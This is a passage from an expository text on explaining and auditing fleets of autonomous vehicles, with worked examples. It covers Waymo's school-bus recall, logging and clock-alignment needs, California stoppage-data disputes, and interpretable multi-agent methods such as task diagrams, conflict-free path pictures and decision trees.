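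When agents learn to communicate by trial and reward, their messages may be numbers with no predefined meaning. If vehicle A sends 0.7 and vehicle B slows down, feature attribution applied to B can show that the number mattered, but not whether it meant "I am going" or "pedestrian ahead". To work that out, the analyst has to know when A sends the number as well as how B responds. Poupart and colleagues think that decoding such messages may amount to finding patterns in them, and suggest that altering messages and watching the effects could help. Robotaxis mostly don't negotiate by radio, so for now this is a problem for research systems.

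Explaining a group's behavior is already difficult in practice when the vehicles belong to rival companies. In the Austin deadlock, calculating how likely the three cars were to block each other would have required the driving policies of all three companies.

### Treating the group as one large agent

The simplest way to explain a group of ten cars is to combine ten single-car explanations. Boggess and colleagues criticise earlier methods because they combine agents' behaviour in a naive or disjointed way, and in their user studies people answered questions better with summaries built for the team. A more serious proposal is to define the whole group as one agent. Its state is the situation of every car, and its action is the combination of all their actions. The other cars are then no longer part of the environment, so in principle every single-agent method applies again.

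One difficulty is the number of possible joint actions. Ten cars with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions. If a computer needed one millisecond to evaluate each, it would take about 2.7 hours to compare them all for a single moment on the road. For 20 cars, it would take about 3,000 years.

An analyst can cut this down by considering only alternatives in which one car acts differently. For ten cars there are 40 of these, and allowing two cars to differ adds 720. This seems reasonable for finding a single badly placed car, but it would miss a jam like the one in the blackout, where changing any one or two requests made almost no difference.

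The other difficulty is that the large agent doesn't exist in a decentralised fleet, because no program observed all ten cars and chose their combined actions. An analyst could still build a model that predicts, perhaps accurately, what the ten cars do together. But an explanation such as "the fleet blocked the junction because it put safety ahead of progress" would describe a trade-off that no part of the fleet made.

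Treating the group as one agent also discards useful knowledge if the auditor knows that the cars choose independently. A general joint policy needs 9,765,624 separate probabilities to describe how ten cars behave in one situation. If the cars choose independently, 40 are enough, four for each car.

The proposal does work when a central program makes the joint decision. A dispatcher that assigns cars to riders, for example, has one set of inputs and one objective. An auditor can ask why it sent car 7 to a particular rider and compare the assignment with the next best one. Such a comparison would explain why five cars ended up on the same street, but not why they then failed to get past each other.

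It can also work for small groups, provided the analyst has all the policies. Two cars with five actions each have only 25 joint actions, few enough for a person to read through. But the analyst would be reading a description of the pair, and would still have to check the separate policies to learn why each car acted as it did.

### When explaining one vehicle is enough

Some fleet-wide failures do not depend on how the cars interact. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while students were getting off. Partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. Reasoning from one car to the fleet is sound here if the incident came from software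 that all the cars ran.

Waymo's account supports that reading. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company submitted that December, the software already had a feature to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as impeding the bus, and the car could then drive on to get out of its way.

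The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. It installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025, before it decided to treat the problem as a recall.

This explanation involves one Waymo, one bus and two parts of the car's software, but no second Waymo. If the fault occurs with probability $q$ each time a car meets a stopped bus, then $n$ meetings produce about $nq$ violations, however the cars are distributed. Someone who understands the fault in one car understands it in all 3,067, and needs only the number of meetings to estimate the total number of violations.

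On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked, as reported in International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car, and that Austin's school district recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six. The recall report's lower figure of 12 counted only citations that Waymo had linked to this fault.

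Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) describes the total as hidden, which makes "most" hard to interpret. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026. This is somewhat reassuring, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

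The later incidents may not all have the same cause as the earlier ones. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus.

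An explanation of the driving software alone would miss the assistance worker's wrong answer. Still, an investigator could explain most of this incident from one car's log and that worker's reply, without looking at the rest of the fleet. If assistance workers often got that question wrong, the fleet would have a shared fault in its assistance desk, and updating the driving software might not fix it.

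### Telling the two kinds of fault apart

The school-bus fault was present in each car, while the blackout jam needed many cars at once. A tester with access to the software can check which kind a new problem is:

1. Put one car in the situation, with everything else following a script, and measure how often the failure occurs per encounter.
2. Add more cars from the fleet, along with anything they share, such as the remote assistants. Keep the situation the same and measure again.
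3. Compare the rates. If the failure is just as frequent with one car, explaining that car is probably enough. If it appears only when the others are present, the explanation has to include them.

In the school-bus case, Waymo's description implies that the failure would show up at step 1. In the blackout, a single car at a dark signal would have asked for help and received a prompt answer, so the jam would have appeared only at step 2. Some problems need both kinds of explanation, such as a failure that occurs in 2% of encounters with one car and 8% with twenty.

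People outside the company can look for a similar pattern in incident counts. If every car has the same fault, doubling the number of cars should roughly double the incidents and leave the rate per mile about the same. If the incidents come from pairs of cars getting in each other's way, doubling the number of cars should roughly quadruple the incidents and double the rate per mile, because 10 cars on the same streets form 45 pairs and 20 cars form 190.

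Failures can happen at the same time without being caused by interaction. Schools tend to finish at similar hours, so ten Waymos might pass ten school buses within a few minutes of each other even if none of them affected the others. The situation therefore has to stay the same between steps 1 and 2.

A test's result also depends on how the tester scripts the remote assistant. In the January incident, the car stopped and asked for help. If a tester had scripted the assistant to always answer correctly, the car would have waited for the bus and passed the test.

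## Getting the records: what must be logged and who may see it

An investigator can't rerun a past event with more cars, so the investigation depends on what the vehicles and the control room happened to record. The recorders that the law requires are mostly meant to explain crashes. They save a short stretch of data from one vehicle when it hits something. If three robotaxis block each other without touching, these recorders may save nothing.

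### What a group reconstruction needs

Fernández Llorca (2025) divides an autonomous vehicle's software into layers, including localisation, perception and prediction, planning, and control. An investigator would want each layer's output for every car near the event, including the car's estimated position, what it detected, what it predicted the others would do, and what it planned to do. The predictions are especially useful when investigating a group of cars, because one car's mistake is often a wrong prediction of what another car will do. The investigator would also want a record of what the cars shared with each other.

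| Record | What to keep | What an investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Each device's clock error against a common standard | Which of two actions came first |
| Vehicle state | Position, speed, detections, predictions and plans of every car in the area, including those that got through | Why some cars stopped and others didn't |
| Software | Version, map and settings on each car at that moment | Whether the cars shared a fault |
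| Messages between vehicles | Content, times of sending and receipt, failed deliveries | Whether a car ignored a message or never received it |
| Dispatcher commands | Trip assignments, parking orders and recalls | Why so many cars were on one street |
| Remote assistance | Each request and answer, with times, and the number of staff on duty | Whether a car was waiting for a person or for the network |
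| Signals and network | Traffic-light states, power cuts, mobile coverage | Whether the cars faced a common outside cause |

A remote assistance log must record when the car sent the request, the desk received it, a worker opened it, the worker answered and the car received the answer. A single "response time" doesn't show where a delay occurred. If a car waited 120 seconds for an answer and the request spent 100 of them in a queue, the company needed more staff or fewer requests. If a worker answered within 20 seconds and the reply then took 100 seconds to reach the car, the network was at fault, which was one of Bryant Walker Smith's early guesses about the San Francisco blackout.

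No single organisation holds all of these records. San Francisco's emergency dispatchers, for example, have their own record of calls to Waymo's hotline, which SFMTA used to show that the hotline had failed before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

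### How a clock error reverses cause and effect

Two cars approach a merge. Car A brakes, and car B brakes 0.6 seconds later because A did. A's clock is right, but B's is one second behind.

| Event | True time (seconds past noon) | Time in the car's log |
|---|---|---|
| A brakes | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| B brakes | 10.6 | 9.6 |

If an investigator merges the two logs, B will appear to have braked 0.4 seconds before A. The investigator will think A reacted to B and will search B's software for the cause of a slowdown that A started.

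If each clock can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ seconds in either direction, the gap between two logged events can be wrong by up to $2\varepsilon$, so their order is certain only when the logged gap is larger than that. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, accepts timestamps accurate to within one second. The clocks of two compliant cars could therefore differ by two seconds, which is longer than the whole exchange at the merge.

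Satellite positioning can supply far more accurate time, but a car may lose the signal in a tunnel or between tall buildings, and the log should note when that happens. The log should also show whether a timestamp marks when a camera took a picture or when the computer wrote the entry.

Investigators can sometimes repair the times afterwards. Suppose A sends a message at $t_1$ on its own clock. B receives it at $t_2$ and replies at $t_3$, both on B's clock, and A receives the reply at $t_4$. If messages take equally long in each direction, B's clock differs from A's by

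$$\theta = \frac{(t_2 - t_1) + (t_3 - t_4)}{2}$$

With times of 5.00, 4.05, 4.10 and 5.15 seconds, $\theta$ is −1.00, so B's clock is a second behind. Adding that second puts B's braking at 10.6, after A's. If the message delays were unequal, the estimate could be off by at most half their total, here 0.05 seconds, which is too small to change the order.

Cars that don't message each other still communicate with their company's servers, so an investigator can compare each car's clock with the server's. If the cars belong to different companies, the investigator could compare their clocks using a traffic light change that both cars filmed.

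### What current rules capture

UN Regulation No. 160 is one of two that deal with recorders inside the car. It covers event data recorders, which save speed, braking and similar data from the last few seconds before a crash. An airbag deployment or an abrupt change of speed triggers a recording, but a traffic jam does not. The regulation excludes the date, time and location of the event, which protects drivers' privacy but prevents investigators from aligning the records of two cars by time.

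Regulation No. 157 adds a data storage system for automated driving, which logs when the automation switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. This log helps establish whether a person or the automation was driving. The device also lets an investigator identify the software version. Neither regulation requires a record of what neighbouring cars did.

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the impact. Since NHTSA amended the order in June 2025, companies have had five days instead of one to report a serious crash, and they no longer have to report minor ones with damage of $1,000 or less. Each report describes one crash, but NHTSA can pool the reports to look for a fault that a whole fleet shares. The order does not require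 companies to report a blocked street where nobody crashed.

California's stoppage reports come closer to a record of a group of vehicles. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires companies to report every stoppage of two minutes or more in passenger service. For each one, the company must give the start and end times, the coordinates and how the stop ended. It must also report whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a junction, a bike lane, public transport or emergency crews. If staff went out to the car, the company adds when they set out and arrived.

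Each row describes one vehicle, but an analyst with all the rows could work out how many cars stood still at the same moment and how close together they were, which an audit of a jam needs. The required fields don't include the software version or the times at which a car asked for help and got an answer, so the analyst couldn't see the queue of help requests behind the jam.

For stops of 30 seconds or more, companies provide only monthly figures for the fleet, such as the mean and median time to resolve a stop. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 stops of 40 seconds in a month, plus 1,500 stops of six minutes on one evening. The median is still 40 seconds and the mean doubles to about 82 seconds, but neither figure shows that the long stops all happened on the same evening.

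The reports are also slow. San Francisco had asked for monthly reporting, but the companies objected to the work involved and questioned whether the commission's staff could analyse data more often. The commission settled on quarterly reports, due a month after the quarter ends. It can still ask for information sooner, as it did after the blackout.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a recorder that stores the status and operation of one vehicle's sensors for 30 seconds before a collision. A company applying for its first permit to deploy driverless cars must also hand over a year of data on immobilised vehicles and braking events, as well as its crash reports. According to Covington, the April 2026 rules also let the DMV send a company a "Preliminary Information Notice" demanding information on traffic violations, risky vehicle behaviour or other issues.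 The DMV could presumably use this power to request records from a whole fleet and its control room, but only if those records exist.

The staffing and response-time records required by Senate Bill 1246 will help with that, but IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the law's requirements don't begin until 2028. The law also allows local penalties when a vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, so operators and cities will both need evidence of when an obstruction began and ended.

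Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government require the company behind an authorised vehicle, and the licensed operator of vehicles with nobody in charge on board, to collect and share information. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame. They can demand evidence from everyone involved, so they could assemble the records of a group of vehicles. But what the vehicles must log depends on further regulations, and the government did not plan to have the full system working until the second half of 2027.

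### The dispute over stoppage events

The definition of a stoppage event was a compromise. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission first proposed reports on every minimal risk condition. Cruise (then a robotaxi company), Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only stopped cars that people had to retrieve. San Francisco thought a record of every call for remote assistance could help, even if many calls didn't indicate a problem. The commission's present definition counts a stop only if the car could not proceed without outside help. Under the companies' version, the blackout would have produced about 63 reports instead of 1,593.

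Waymo objects to the condition about outside help, arguing that nobody can always be certain whether a car needed the help it got unless an expert reviews the stop by hand. For example, a car might ask for confirmation while waiting behind another vehicle, and then move off because that vehicle did. Another difficulty is that the definition counts time from when the car stops, even if the stop was routine. A car that waits 90 seconds at a red light and then another 30 for an answer has a two-minute stoppage event.

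Waymo and the industry's trade association also warned the commission that the public would misread such data. The commission called the concern premature, but after the blackout officials apparently mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

Still, it doesn't take an expert to establish where a car stood and for how long. In the first quarter of 2025, while companies set up their systems, the commission left out the condition about outside help and collected every stop of two minutes or more. Doing this permanently would avoid arguments over whether a car needed help, but would fill the reports with stops caused by ordinary congestion. An auditor could instead keep the existing count and ask experts to review a random sample. Reviewing 200 of the 1,593 stops would be enough to estimate the share that actually needed help to within about seven percentage points, at 95% confidence.

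At the hearing transcribed in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Waymo's lawyer claimed that even the total number of stopped cars was a trade secret. He said a competitor could combine that number with a map of the dark traffic lights to work out how heavily Waymo was using its fleet. The judge, Robert Mason, asked whether a figure such as 75 vehicles would be confidential on its own, and the lawyer said yes.

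This reasoning is somewhat persuasive for detailed records. A competitor who knew how often a Waymo stops at a dark signal could use the number of stops to estimate the number of crossings, and so how busy the cars were. The time and place of every stop could also show where Waymo concentrates its vehicles and perhaps where its passengers were going. The reasoning is much less persuasive for a citywide total, especially since the state already publishes Waymo's rides and miles. Three weeks after the hearing, Waymo released the total and the number of cars in the area, but maintained that it had not given up its claim to confidentiality.

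San Francisco wants the number, duration and location of stops made public. SFMTA, the city's transportation agency, argues that the stops happen on public roads and that the city needs the details to plan for emergencies. For instance, the records might show that cars repeatedly stop near a depot close to a fire station. The city can't see the detailed reports that Waymo sends to the commission, and its own records are incomplete. The city also took up Waymo's point about expert review and proposed that city staff and the company review the stops together.

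Emergency planning is a stronger reason to give the data to the city than to publish it. The argument for publishing it is that outsiders could check both the company and its regulator. A board member of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance told the hearing that the public's need to know during and after an emergency overrides any claim to secrecy. The service workers' union SEIU warned that companies had used such claims to delay the release of ride-hailing data. SFMTA has cited commission rulings from 2020 and 2021 on confidentiality requests by Uber and Lyft. It wants a table that settles in advance which fields are public, so that the parties don't dispute each report.

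On balance, San Francisco has the better argument on number and duration. Location is harder to settle, but publishing only the nearest junction, after a delay of a few months, would protect most of what Waymo could reasonably want to hide. The city's emergency planners would need the exact coordinates sooner, and could receive them under an agreement not to release them.

The CPUC has not settled the matter. In 2024 it postponed a ruling until companies had made complete claims covering the new data, and the proposed decision it issued in September 2026 has no section on stoppage data or confidentiality. A state bill that did not become law would have gone further. One version, reproduced in LegiScan's *CA AB3061*, would have required the DMV to publish companies' incident reports in an open electronic form. Another version, also on LegiScan, would have required the time of each immobilisation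 in coordinated universal time, its length in seconds and its coordinates to five decimal places (about a metre).

### Sharing records across companies

In the Austin deadlock, Waymo, Zoox and Tesla each held part of the record. None of them would want to share its predictions and plans with the other two, but an investigator needs all three sets.

One solution is a trusted third party that receives each company's logs, aligns the clocks and answers agreed questions without passing the logs on. It might report that in 12 of 40 meetings on narrow streets, two cars from different companies each waited for the other. US airlines already share flight data in a similar way, through a non-profit called MITRE, which pools the data and looks for shared risks without identifying the airline. Robotaxi companies would need to agree on who pays, which questions are allowed and whether a court can demand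 the files. If only three companies operate on a street, removing their names would do little to hide their identities.

Redaction lets a company release a record after removing sensitive parts. The company can remove passengers' names without making the event harder to reconstruct. Times and places need more care, because rounding every time to the nearest quarter of an hour, for example, would protect riders but destroy the order of events. A better method is to replace each vehicle's identity with a code that stays the same throughout the event, and to give times in seconds from its start. An auditor can then follow one car through the jam, although someone who knows when and where the jam happened may still be able to identify the car.

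California now has roughly regulator-only access for stoppage data. This gives officials the full record with little risk of a leak, but everyone else has to trust their analysis. It can also leave the data with an agency that doesn't consider the problem its responsibility. The utilities commission receives the stoppage reports but leaves road safety to the DMV. The commission's 2024 decision does allow sharing with other agencies, and an earlier draft of SB 1246 would have let the DMV share its records in the other direction.

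Under any of these arrangements, a company could alter its logs before handing them over. To make such changes detectable, it can file a daily fingerprint of its logs with the regulator. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the contents of the files. It doesn't reveal those contents, but if anyone edits the files later, they will no longer match it. The regulator can't tell from the fingerprint whether the files were complete to begin with.

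### How missing data appears in a finished audit

A careful auditor reports whether the company supplied, withheld or never made each record on the reconstruction list, so readers can see which conclusions rest on evidence. If an audit leaves this out, readers can still see the gaps from the kind of statements it contains.

When records are incomplete, an auditor may have only an upper limit instead of an exact count. San Francisco didn't know how many cars people had retrieved during the blackout, so it worked from Waymo's percentage and assumed that the number was as high as 64. A report may give the number of stops but not the number of crossings, so readers can't calculate a rate. A timeline may follow one company's cars in detail but show other companies' cars only as objects that those cars detected.

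Missing logs can also bias a result, because the cars in the worst trouble may be the least able to upload. Suppose 100 cars stop during an outage, and 20 of them lose their connection and never send a log. Staff had to retrieve four of the other 80, or 5%. The true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 4%, if the 20 missing cars all drove off by themselves, to 24%, if staff had to retrieve every one of them. The auditor should report that range and note that the true rate may be toward the upper end, since a car without a connection can't receive an answer.

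An auditor can't tell from California's stoppage reports alone whether an assistance desk was overloaded, because companies don't have to report when a car asked for help or when it got an answer. The auditor could truthfully write that the reports contained no evidence of overload even if the queue had been long, and readers could easily miss that the relevant data was missing.

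## Describing what the group does in a form people can check

Even when the logs are complete, somebody has to turn them into a description of the group's behavior that a regulator or a fire chief could check. Ten cars, for example, leave an investigator with ten long files. An analyst can write this description afterwards from the logs, and developers can make the job easier by building controllers that people can read.

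### Merging task lists into one diagram

Boggess and colleagues start from tasks, such as rescuing a victim or opening a door, instead of individual movements. For each run, their software works like this:

1. It lists the tasks each agent completed, in order, inferring them from the agent's rewards and from changes in what the agent observed.
2. It takes the agents one at a time and gives each new task a node in a diagram. An arrow leads to the node from the agent's previous task, or from a common starting point if this is the agent's first. If the task already has a node because another agent took part in it, the software adds this agent's name there.
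3. It deletes any arrow that only repeats what a longer chain of arrows already shows.

The result is a Hasse diagram, a standard way to draw a set of things when only some of them have a known order.

A junction with four cars is simple enough to work through by hand. Car A is heading north and car B south, so they can cross together. Car C is heading east and has to wait for both. Car D is turning right and doesn't block anyone. Once A and B are clear, they exchange a message with C that gives C use of the junction, and all three cars log this handover.

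| Car | Tasks in its own log, in order |
|---|---|
| A | A crosses, handover |
| B | B crosses, handover |
| C | Handover, C crosses |
| D | D turns right |

Car A contributes a chain from the start to "A crosses" to "handover". Car B adds "B crosses", with an arrow to the handover node that already exists, and B's name goes on that node. C's first task is the handover, so C's name goes there too, with an arrow straight from the start and another leading on to "C crosses". D adds "D turns right". The arrow from the start to the handover is now superfluous, because the chain through "A crosses" already leads there. Without it, the diagram has six nodes and six arrows:

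```
start --+--> A crosses --+
        |                +--> handover (A, B, C) --> C crosses
        +--> B crosses --+
        |
        +--> D turns right
```

No arrow connects D to the other cars, so the diagram doesn't specify whether D turned before, during or after them. It also doesn't specify whether A or B crossed first.

The method ignores timestamps, so a slow clock like the one in the earlier merge example can't reverse the order of events. It orders events using only each car's own sequence and the tasks that cars completed together. An auditor with good clocks could still add times to the nodes, but knowing that D turned two seconds before C crossed would not show that C had been waiting for D.

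### Answers with "must" and "may"

The software can also answer three kinds of question in words. For "when does C cross?", it collects diagrams from many simulated runs and finds the node for C's crossing in each. Tasks with a chain of arrows to or from that node have a known order, and the software marks all others as uncertain. It then uses the Quine-McCluskey procedure, a standard way to shorten true-or-false formulas, to find a minimal set of conditions that separates C's crossing from the other points in the runs. Known conditions become "must" and uncertain ones become "may". For the junction, the answer would be roughly: *A and B must cross, and the handover must take place. D may need to turn right.*

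To answer "why doesn't C cross when only A has crossed?", the software compares that situation with the successful runs and reports what is missing, which here would be B's crossing, the handover and possibly D's turn. To answer "what happens after the handover?", it lists the tasks that come directly after the handover, then adds as possibilities the tasks that have no fixed order relative to it. The answer here is that C crosses and D may turn right.

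"Must" is stronger than the evidence supports. On an empty road, C could presumably cross without A or B present, but if both were present in every run, the answer would still list their crossings as requirements. Finding out whether C would have crossed anyway requires replaying the event without A. The runs can also miss rare exceptions. If C never crosses before the handover in 100 independent runs, it could still do so in up to about 3% of runs, at 95% confidence.

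### What the tests measured

Boggess and colleagues tested the method in four simulated grid worlds where agents see only nearby squares. For comparison, they summarised each agent separately with an existing single-agent method and set the summaries side by side. The table shows results for the largest version of each world, with agents that trained together and acted separately. The last two columns give the number of conditions in the answers to "when" questions.

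| Simulated world | Agents | Tasks | Nodes in the diagram | Nodes in the single-agent summaries | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 | 9 | 2 |
| Foraging | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 | 13 | 11 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 | 0 | 153 |
| Pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 | 8 | 3 |

The reduction from 534 nodes to 8 is smaller than it looks, because each diagram covers one run while the single-agent summaries cover all 100. In the rescue world, every run produced a different diagram, so showing them all would take 800 nodes, more than the single-agent summaries need. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one, but no diagram is the most frequent when all of them differ. They also point out that the 100 diagrams had only six distinct arrow counts. This suggests some regularity,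 although two diagrams with the same number of arrows can describe quite different behaviour.

The warehouse result is the most worrying for robotaxi operators. The robots worked so asynchronously that the software couldn't establish a single "must" condition, and a list of 153 things that might matter is of little use. Robotaxis are probably more like the warehouse robots than the rescue team, because they rarely complete tasks jointly, and without joint tasks nothing connects one car's list to another's.

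In the first of two user studies, 20 people from university mailing lists answered six questions with each kind of summary. They got 4.25 right on average with the new method and 3.1 with the single-agent summaries. Of seven ratings, such as satisfaction and trustworthiness, only completeness was significantly higher for the new method. The interface converted each diagram into a table of which robot did what and a list of ordering rules, and participants worked from those, so the study supports the content of the summaries more than the diagram format.

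The other study had 21 participants and tested the answers to questions. People predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with these answers than with the comparison explanations on all three question types, and gave them higher ratings on all seven measures. But the comparison explanations left out the "may" conditions, which participants needed for some questions that offered "maybe" as an answer or asked which tasks *could* come next. The study therefore shows that the "may" conditions are useful, but is weaker evidence that this way of expressing them is clear.

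The method records only completed tasks, so it is a poor fit for standoffs. In the Austin deadlock, no car would have completed its task of getting past the others, so the diagram might contain little more than the starting point. A "why not" question would work better, since answering it involves comparing the stuck situation with runs in which the cars got through. Producing those runs would again require all three companies' policies. A smaller problem is that the software gives each task name only one node, so an analyst would have to number each time the Cybercab reversed.

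### Pictures in which no paths cross

Sometimes a supervisor only needs to know whether a plan is free of collisions. A map of every vehicle's path is hard to check, because paths often cross harmlessly at different times. Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2022), in *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding*, split a plan into periods so that no two paths touch within any one period, and draw a picture of each period. If two vehicles' lines don't meet in a picture, those vehicles can't collide during that period. This should be easy to check by eye, because the human visual system detects crossing lines at an early stage of processing.

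In this small example, two cars pass through the same square, X:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A is in square | a | b | X | c | d |
| Car B is in square | e | e | f | X | g |

A single picture would show the two lines crossing at X. The software instead extends the first picture one step at a time. At step 4, B enters a square that A has already used in this picture, so the software starts a second picture at that step. The first picture covers steps 1 to 3 and the second covers steps 4 to 5, and each shows two separate lines. For a given plan, this procedure is quick and always finds the smallest number of pictures.

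Finding a plan that needs only a few pictures is much harder. The problem is NP-complete even for two agents, so no known method solves every case quickly as the map grows. Kottinger and colleagues adapted a planner that first finds a path for each agent alone and then looks for collisions. When two agents would collide, the planner tries barring each one in turn from that place at that moment and finds it a new path. The adapted version also counts a path that forces an extra picture as a conflict.

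Reducing the number of pictures makes the paths longer. In an example with four agents at a road crossing, the shortest plan takes two pictures, and a plan that takes only one is longer. On a 33-by-33 grid with 30 agents, one version of the planner reduced the number of pictures from roughly 24 to 6. It took about as much computing time as the ordinary planner, but its paths were longer, and in principle it can miss a solution that exists.

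The longer paths can also make a plan safer. If the whole plan fits in one picture, the paths never touch, so a vehicle that runs early or late can't hit another. In the two-picture example above, if B ran one step early, it would meet A at X.

Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2020), in *MAPS-X*, applied the same idea to groups of two or three simulated robots that, like real vehicles, have to steer and accelerate and can't jump between squares. For three robots in a hallway, planning took 4 seconds on average with no limit on the number of pictures, and 29 seconds with a limit of one. With that limit, the planner failed to find a plan within 100 seconds in 6.5% of runs.

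Checking the pictures for safety can miss some collisions. The pictures treat vehicles as points, so two cars whose lines run a metre apart would pass the check and still hit each other. According to the 2020 paper, the method extends easily to robots with a shape, and this extension is essential for cars. In the grid version, two vehicles that swap places exactly between two pictures would also not show up as a crossing. The planner rules out such swaps, but the supervisor's job is to check the planner, so the supervisor should compare the end of each picture with the start of the next.

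Neither paper tested whether people find collisions faster or more reliably with the pictures. The method also needs every vehicle's planned path in advance, so it suits a depot or a drone team with one planner better than robotaxis meeting on a street. An analyst could split recorded paths in the same way after an event, which would help with a collision but not with a standoff, because three stationary cars would produce a single picture showing no collision.

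### Decision trees for a whole team

Instead of using diagrams and pictures to describe what the controllers did or plan to do, developers can use controllers that people can read. The main attraction of a readable controller is that its explanation can't differ from what the software did. This is true only if the readable part really determines the action, which has to be checked for each design. Poupart and colleagues argue that such controllers often perform worse, scale poorly to several agents and can fail to capture emergent behaviour, so it is better to train ordinary networks and explain them afterwards.

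The clearest example is a decision tree, which picks an action through a series of yes-or-no comparisons. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) first trains a neural network for each agent. It then lets decision trees control the agents in simulation, records the action the networks would have taken in each situation, and fits new trees to those actions, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would have worse consequences.

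Training each tree separately can't account for mistakes by the other trees, so *MAVIPER* grows the team's trees together, one level at a time. Before adding a level, the software predicts what each teammate's finished tree would do. It drops situations in which too few trees would act correctly, because one agent's correct action may be of little use when its teammates act incorrectly.

Milani and colleagues tested trees with at most six levels in three small simulated games. When a tree replaced only one agent's network, the team kept more than 75% of its original performance in every game. Replacing the whole team's networks is a harder test. In a game where two defenders have to cover two targets at once, trees trained together succeeded about 77% of the time, averaged over a range of opponents, compared with 33% for trees trained separately.

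Comparing the trees suggested why. When the two defenders' trees were trained together, each defender usually relied mostly on the position of a different target, but when the trees were trained separately, both relied mostly on the position of the same one. Developers could spot this fault before deployment, but only by looking at both trees.

Here the tree is the controller, so the part people can read fully determines the action. Reading a whole team is still hard because the number of combinations multiplies with each added tree, as the number of joint actions does. Two six-level trees with up to 64 endpoints each have up to 4,096 combinations of endpoints. The trees in these games also receive positions and speeds as inputs. A real car would still need neural networks to get those from its cameras, and a tree can't explain errors in its inputs.

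### Named facts between seeing and acting

A concept layer makes a neural network readable at one point in the middle. The network first estimates a set of named facts, such as "an opponent is within reach", and then chooses an action based on them. In the strict version, the second half of the network receives only these estimates. A looser version adds a side channel that carries unnamed information.

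Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested both versions in a game of tag where one team defends a goal against another. The named facts were about the opponents: whether one was within reach, which one to pursue, where each was and which way it faced, and their team's strategy. The looser version learned only some of these facts. The table gives the defenders' win rates with two players on each side.

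| Model | Simulation | Real robots | Real robots, facts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named facts only | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Named facts and side channel | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| No named facts | 0.19 | 0.35 | not possible |

In simulation, the team performed much better when it had to learn the facts. On real robots, all three models did badly. The model without named facts did slightly better than the others, but its robots drove in circles while constantly trying to tag. With 20 games per model, the difference between 0.25 and 0.35 is only two games.

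The last column shows whether the named facts drive the action. The researchers replaced each wrong estimate with the true value while the robots played. The strict model went from 5 wins in 20 to 19, so its decisions depended on the named facts, and most of its losses came from wrong estimates of them. Correcting the facts didn't help the looser model at all. It had no named facts for position and direction, which mattered most, so nobody could correct its errors about them or find the cause of its losses by reading its named facts alone.

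For a fleet, facts about teammates would be more useful. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a strict concept layer and suggests that, after a collision, comparing the two agents' estimates may show which of them misjudged its teammate's position. Comparing their estimates of a fact such as "the other car will wait" could also help explain a standoff. Training such a layer requires the true value of every fact. A simulator can easily supply these values, but on real roads someone would have to work out afterwards what each car had been about to do.

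### Traffic signals that follow a formula

Traffic signals may be the best candidates for readable control because a signal has only a few possible actions. Each action is a phase, a set of movements that can safely have a green light together. A readable controller calculates a score for every phase and gives green to the highest. *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* (2019) argued that signals need interpretable rules for liability reasons and to guarantee performance, but it assumed that rules of a certain mathematical form are interpretable.

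Liao, Mei and Zhang (2025), in *SymLight*, search for one short formula that every junction can use. It scores each movement through the junction, and a phase's score is the sum over its movements. The paper builds this formula as an illustration:

$$\text{priority} = W_{\text{in}} \times W_{\text{in}} - W_{\text{out}}$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ is the share of all vehicles at the junction that are waiting to enter it on a given lane, and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the share waiting on the lane they would leave by. If half the vehicles are waiting to enter and a tenth are waiting on the exit lane, the movement scores 0.5² − 0.1 = 0.15. If 30% are waiting to enter and the exit lane is clear, it scores 0.3² − 0 = 0.09.

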